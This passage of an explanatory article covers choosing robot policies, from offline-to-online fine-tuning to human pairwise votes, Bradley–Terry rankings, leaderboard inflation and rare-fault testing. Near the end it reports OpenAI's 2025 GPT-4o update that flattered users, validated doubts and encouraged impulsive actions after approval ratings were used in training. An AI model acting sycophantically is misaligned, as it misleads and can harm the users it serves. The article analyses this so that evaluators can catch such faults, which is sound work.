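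This method uses ordinary returns, but a hospital could replace each trip's return with a supervisor's score. The assumption about similar policies would still be reasonable, since a supervisor will probably give similar scores to robots that drive alike. FQE would need rewards in the logs, which could perhaps be reconstructed from patients' ratings.

The hospital could estimate disagreement before any trial. The method already looks up each candidate's action in 1,000 recorded states, so a supervisor could say what they would do in those states, and a program could count how often each candidate differs. This would take 1,000 judgements in total, instead of up to 1,000 per trip. But like FQE, this estimate would miss situations that a candidate gets into but the operators never did.

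### Choosing while the policies are still learning

If the hospital allows its robots to learn during the trials, it has to find the policy that will be best afterwards. This may not be the one that starts best, because candidates may improve quickly or get worse with practice. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, July 2026) combines selection with fine-tuning.

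They train 16 candidates, using four offline algorithms with four settings each. In every round, one candidate practises for 4,000 steps and then has a test of 1,000 steps. The method fits a straight line to its last few test results and extends the line a few rounds ahead, with a margin of error that is wider for erratic results. It then picks the candidate with the lowest value of

(best result so far − forecast) / margin of error

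Suppose the best result so far is 80. One policy has a forecast of 75 and a margin of 5, so its value is (80 − 75) / 5 = 1. Another has a forecast of 60 and a margin of 40, so its value is (80 − 60) / 40 = 0.5. The second policy practises next because it would match the best result by exceeding its forecast by only half its margin, while the first would need to exceed its forecast by its full margin.

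The experiments covered 23 datasets of simulated robots and mazes. On the scale used here, 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best policy that any choice of candidate and practice time could have produced:

| Method | 750,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Best candidate without fine-tuning | 28.9 | 28.6 |
| Fine-tune one random candidate | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| Fine-tune all candidates equally | 60.8 | 63.1 |
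| Choose which to fine-tune | 76.6 | 82.3 |

With 750,000 steps, the method did better than either alternative with a million, so it needed at least a quarter less interaction. It was less reliable on individual tasks with the smaller budget. On Hopper's medium dataset, for example, it scored 45.7, while fine-tuning a random candidate scored 55.4. It also did poorly on Swimmer and the four-legged Ant, where policies often needed long training before they improved, so the method could use its whole budget switching between candidates.

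The table does not show how much of the gain requires fine-tuning, but an earlier version of the work, *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues, 2026), compares results with and without it on 16 locomotion datasets. With 160,000 steps, the policy that off-policy evaluation ranked highest scored 31.0, and fine-tuning raised its score only to 36.7. Testing all 16 candidates equally and deploying the best without fine-tuning scored 78.5, and the combined method scored 85.0. Most of the improvement over choosing from the logs therefore came from running the candidates. On Walker2d, with twice the budget, testing alone did as well as the combined method.

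The hospital may not have to choose a single policy. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a bandit that switches among five candidate policies according to the current state. In its tests on 12 new tasks, no single candidate controlled a whole run. A hospital robot could use one policy in corridors and another in wards, but it would then be harder to tell how much each policy contributed to a supervisor's score for a trip.

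Neither version of Bozkurt and colleagues' work uses human scores. In the July version, a budget of a million steps allows 200 rounds, so a supervisor could score every test with 200 judgements in total. But those scores would only guide which candidate practises next. Practice would still need a reward at every step, which the hospital would have to write by hand or learn, with some error, from people's comparisons.

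## Choosing a policy by asking people to compare behaviour

The bandit methods above need a number for every trial, and people may not use numbers consistently. Someone might rate a trip 7 out of 10 on Monday and rate the same trip 6 on Friday. Comparisons don't need a scale, because the hospital can have two candidate policies make the same delivery and ask someone who watches both trips to vote for the better one. This requires running both policies, either in the building or in a good simulator.

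### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into a ranking. It works as it does for segments, except that each score θ belongs to a whole policy. A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose people preferred policy A to policy B in 14 of 20 comparisons, and B to C in 12 of 20. The gap between A and B is log(14/6) = 0.85, and the gap between B and C is log(12/8) = 0.41. A therefore scores 1.25 above C, so the model predicts that people would prefer A to C 78% of the time, although nobody compared the two. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, but votes on nine well-chosen pairs are enough to link them all.

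As with segments, the scores are only relative, so the top candidate may still perform badly. If the hospital includes its current robot among the candidates, the votes at least show whether the winner is better than that robot.

### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose people prefer one policy to another with probability *p*. The number of comparisons needed to tell *p* from 50% is about

[1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

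The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when people like both policies equally. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| True share of votes for the better policy | Gap in Bradley–Terry scores | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 783 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 194 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 47 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 20 |

If each comparison takes two three-minute trips, 47 comparisons take just under five hours of driving and 783 take 78 hours. Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. The formula assumes independent votes. If one nurse casts all 47 votes on the same corridor, the result may not hold for other nurses or corridors.

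The hospital rarely needs to determine which of two policies is better when only about 55% of people prefer one, since people who are almost indifferent lose little if it deploys the other. Votes are more useful for separating candidates that differ clearly. Comparing every pair would take too many votes for a first sift, because 600 candidates form 179,700 pairs. An estimate from the logs, such as FQE, could first reduce the list to about ten.

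### When preferences form a cycle

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, they also usually prefer A to C. A group can break this rule even if every member is consistent. Suppose a third of the staff rank the policies A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds of the staff prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the model gives all three policies the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although the actual split is two to one.

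When the pairs receive unequal numbers of votes, the model's winner depends on which pair received the most. If the hospital collects 120 votes on A and B but only 30 on each of the other pairs, the scores are 0.23 for A, 0 for C and −0.23 for B. The model then predicts that 56% of people prefer A to C, although two thirds prefer C. If the hospital had collected the 120 votes on C and A instead, C would have come first. The hospital should therefore look at the direct results between the leading candidates as well as their scores.

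A cycle can also arise by chance. If three policies are equally good and chance decides each comparison, the results form a cycle a quarter of the time. Collecting more votes will usually show that such a cycle was accidental. More votes can't resolve a real cycle, so someone has to decide whose preferences, or which kinds of trip, matter most.

Changing the mix of tasks can distort the ranking too. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated votes comparing four language models on two kinds of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on one kind but only 20% of the time on the other. When the mix of tasks shifted halfway through and one model was removed at the same time, the ranking of the remaining three changed. A hospital that drops weak candidates early should keep the mix of trips the same throughout.

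### Blind comparisons in many laboratories

For *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) organised comparisons of this kind at seven universities that own the same type of robot arm. An evaluator arranged objects, wrote an instruction and ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions, without knowing which policies they were. The evaluator then gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, named the better one and explained why. Evaluators could choose their own tasks because only the two runs within a comparison had to match.

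Evaluators collected 612 pairwise comparisons of seven policies, which had learned from recorded robot data but not with the offline algorithms described above. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on each task, making 4,284 runs, and used the average progress in these runs as the reference. The ranking from votes matched the reference better than a conventional test on 17 fixed tasks did. However, the reference used the same tasks as the votes, which gave the votes an advantage over the conventional test.

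About 100 comparisons, fewer than five for each of the 21 pairs, were enough for a good ranking. So few were enough because the model pools votes across pairs, and presumably also because some of the policies differed a great deal. The votes also captured differences that the progress scores missed. Evaluators regularly gave two policies the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for instance because it moved faster.

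The plain Bradley–Terry model treats every vote alike, although a task that defeats both policies provides little evidence about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore sort the comparisons into hidden types of task, which their algorithm infers from the votes alone. For a single type with difficulty τ, and ignoring each policy's special strengths, the chance that A beats B is

σ(θ_A − τ) · (1 − σ(θ_B − τ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

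This amounts to the chance that A succeeds and B fails. If A's score is 1 above the difficulty and B's score equals it, only A succeeds 37% of the time and only B succeeds 13%. If the difficulty rises by 4, these figures fall to 5% and 2%, so most votes on such tasks are close to guesses. This version matched the reference ranking better than the plain model.

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 5,699 blind comparisons of eight AI systems for *RoboColosseum*, using four kinds of robot at 124 sites. Their main ranking is based on whether each system completed the task, not on the evaluator's preference, so it is only indirect evidence about votes. They also split the sites at random into two halves and ranked the systems separately in each. The two rankings agreed on the order of about 85% of pairs of systems for two kinds of robot, but only 59% for a third, compared with the 50% expected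 from guessing.

A policy can also win comparisons while failing most of its tasks. In their results, one of the five specialised robot policies did best in direct comparisons in all six task categories, yet it completed only 6% to 13% of the tasks in each. Further training can also change the ranking. On one robot, a policy went from last of the five to first after fine-tuning, although the tasks and the measure of performance also changed. A hospital that plans to keep training its robot should therefore repeat the votes afterwards.

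### Spending votes where they matter

Comparing every pair equally often wastes votes on pairs whose order is already clear. After an initial round, Nguyen and colleagues chose each new pair with a probability proportional to

√(v / n) − √(v / (n + 1))

where *n* is the number of comparisons so far and *v* is the estimated variance for that pair. This is roughly how much one more comparison would shrink the uncertainty. With equal variances, a pair with four comparisons is about 14 times as likely to come up as a pair with 25. The ranking agreed with the final one on about 90% of pairs after 400 to 500 comparisons, while uniform sampling needed about 1,000. In a separate test with random subsets of the data, 95% agreement took about 4,755 comparisons. The final ranking came from the same data, so agreement was bound to rise as the subsets grew.

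A hospital may also have old comparisons of logged trips. PSPL (posterior sampling for preference learning), the method of Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, combines these with new ones:

1. Use the old data to work out how plausible each reward function and each model of the environment is.
2. Draw two reward functions and two models at random, with plausible ones more likely to come up.
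3. Compute the best policy for each draw, and run both policies once.
4. Ask the rater which trip was better, update the plausibilities and return to step 2.
5. When the budget runs out, return the best policy for the most plausible reward function and model.

While the data still fit many explanations, the two draws often lead to very different policies, so a person's comparison of them is informative. As the data increasingly favour one explanation, both draws lead to policies closer to the best policy.

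PSPL describes the quality of the old answers with two numbers. The first, β, measures how consistently the rater follows their own idea of a good trip, and at β = 0 the answers are random. The second, λ, measures how close that idea is to the true reward. The rater's weight for each feature differs from the true one by a random error with standard deviation 1/λ. Suppose the true weights are 1 for a minute saved and 1.5 for a close pass avoided. With λ = 2, there is a 24% chance that the rater values the minute more, and asking the same person again won't correct this. With λ = 10, the chance is about 0.02%.

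Agnihotri and colleagues prove a bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best one. Without constants and logarithms, it is

√(δ · S²AH³ / K)

S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps, and K is the number of new comparisons. δ is an upper limit on the chance that a policy estimated from the old comparisons alone is poor. Either quadrupling K or cutting δ to a quarter halves the bound. But the paper's formula for δ depends only on the number of old comparisons and the rater's competence, not on which trips the comparisons show. If every logged trip took the corridor, the bound would still shrink toward zero as the dataset grew. This contradicts the results on coverage, so the bound can't hold for every dataset.

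In two small simulated tasks, PSPL came closer to the best policy than two earlier methods. One of them was not given the old comparisons, so only the other was a fair competitor. PSPL also beat that method in an image-generation test that started from a public dataset of human preferences. In the simulated tasks, more old data and a more competent rater improved PSPL's results. However, the algorithm has to know or estimate β and λ.

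PSPL builds new policies in every round and runs them immediately, which would be risky in a hospital. The hospital could adapt PSPL by using each random draw to select the policy that ranks best under that draw, choosing only from candidates that are already trained and checked.

Sometimes the aim is to pick a shortlist, such as the best five of 60 policies, for a longer trial. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) combines comparisons with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single items. A rating needs only one trip and quickly gives a rough idea of how good a policy is. Comparisons are better at separating policies that are close in quality, but early comparisons may waste time on two bad ones.

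The method keeps an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for each candidate. In its simplest version, it sets a threshold *q* so that the expected number of candidates above it equals the number wanted. It then adds up the expected size of its mistakes, meaning how far each chosen candidate may fall below *q* and each rejected one may lie above it. It next asks the question expected to reduce this total most relative to the question's cost.

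Suppose the hospital wants two of four policies, with estimates of 8, 6.3, 5.7 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 6. The expected mistake is about 0.27 for each middle policy and less than 0.01 for each of the others. Halving the standard deviation for the policy at 6.3 would cut its expected mistake to 0.08, so the next questions should concern the middle two.

This simple version overvalues ratings because it credits them for revealing how good the candidates are on average, which does not affect the choice. Goldberger and Rudi correct for this by letting the threshold move with the candidates' qualities. Near the end of the budget, they switch to a rule that considers only the immediate improvement in the shortlist. That rule can get stuck if used from the start, because often no single answer would change the shortlist. They report that the combined method beats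 the few existing alternatives, but only in simulations. Human raters may also differ from one another more than the model assumes.

### Letting a model vote first

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can evaluate some of the behaviour in place of people. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used one to choose among policies for a racing video game. These policies trained online in the game, so the study is relevant to choosing a policy but not to offline training.

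In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions, and the researchers trained policies on five of them. A vision-language model compared all ten pairs of policies using video and driving data, and the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model to pick the winner from these comparisons. One of the researchers then watched the winner and wrote comments, which the language model used to write the next reward functions. The person reviewed one policy per round instead of judging ten pairs.

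Ten people who knew the game also judged pairs of policies without knowing where the policies came from. The model's judgments matched theirs 74.1% of the time, and they agreed with each other 78.5% of the time. With video alone, the model's match rate fell to 63%. The model depended heavily on the driving data, and a hospital would have comparable data only for things its sensors record.

The researchers ran the whole process ten times and checked whether each final policy kept collisions and time off the track within set limits. With human comments, all ten policies passed. Only three passed when a language model wrote the comments, although the same vision-language model still chose the winners. A third version kept the human comments but trained only one policy per round, leaving no choice to make, and eight of its ten final policies passed. Human review therefore seems to have mattered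 more than the automatic votes for keeping policies within the limits. Choosing among several policies may have helped with speed, since three of the ten final policies beat an expert-designed racing program, compared with one of ten when each round trained only one.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose five candidates are exactly as good as the hospital's current robot, and people compare each one with it 100 times. Each candidate has a true win rate of 50%, and its measured win rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The highest of the five measured rates is on average about 1.2 standard errors too high, or 56%. With 27 candidates, the highest is about 2.0 standard errors too high, or 60%. If we tested the winner without accounting for the other 26 candidates, we would often conclude that it was a real improvement.

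The winner's score can be corrected by testing the winner again and ignoring the votes that selected it. In 100 fresh comparisons, the same candidate would win 50% on average. If the candidates differ in quality, trying more of them is still worthwhile, because the best of 27 is probably better than the best of five.

Singh and colleagues found this problem on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between answers from two anonymous language models. The site ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Some companies could test many private versions and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. This case and the one in the next section concern language models that did not learn by the offline methods described above, so they are evidence only about choosing among trained models.

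To show the effect, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. On this scale, a model with a 17-point lead over another wins about 52% of the votes between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so identical models could easily differ by this much. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

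The size of the inflation is disputed. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena, which runs the website, replied that these figures depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the gain fades as new votes arrive. Both sides have an interest, since the website is Arena's own and many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which enters models on it.

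The disagreement is partly about what counts as inflation. If the versions differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real and the rest is luck. Arena considers it useful to find the best version. For 50 equal versions, the expected excess is about 2.2 standard errors, so an excess of 11 points corresponds to a standard error of about 5. With the wider margins in the experiment with two copies, the expected excess would be about 24 points. Arena said it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in after release, if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Singh and colleagues want private versions limited and every result published.

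### When people prefer the wrong policy

Fresh votes correct for luck but not for a fault that voters like or fail to notice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

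The company's standard tests before release had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Such trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company followed the users' response and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call". It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

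More votes would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same mistake. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI believes can favour agreeable answers. User approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release. A hospital has the same problem if the people whose preferences trained its robot also choose the final policy. Patients might prefer a robot that stops to let them pat it, even if this delays the ward's medicine.

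The account is the company's own, and it gives no figures for the user trial or for how often expert testers raise doubts about updates that turn out well. The testers' main concern was a change in tone and style, so their warning was less clear at the time than it seems in hindsight. Still, their testing was the only check that found anything wrong.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing by experts and, in some cases, to try updates first with volunteers. For the hospital, this means letting a nurse or safety engineer reject the winning policy, and asking them to write down their reasons before they see the votes. A formal safety test such as POSTPI's can't replace this review, because it also relies on people's preferences.

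Rare faults need separate tests. If a policy drives dangerously on one trip in 50, there is a 39% chance that 47 comparisons will include no dangerous trips. The policy could then win most of the votes because it is faster on the other trips. The hospital can instead stage the situation it fears, for example by having a staff member step out in front of the robot 100 times. If the robot stops every time, the hospital can be 95% confident that the robot fails to stop in fewer than about 3% of such encounters.
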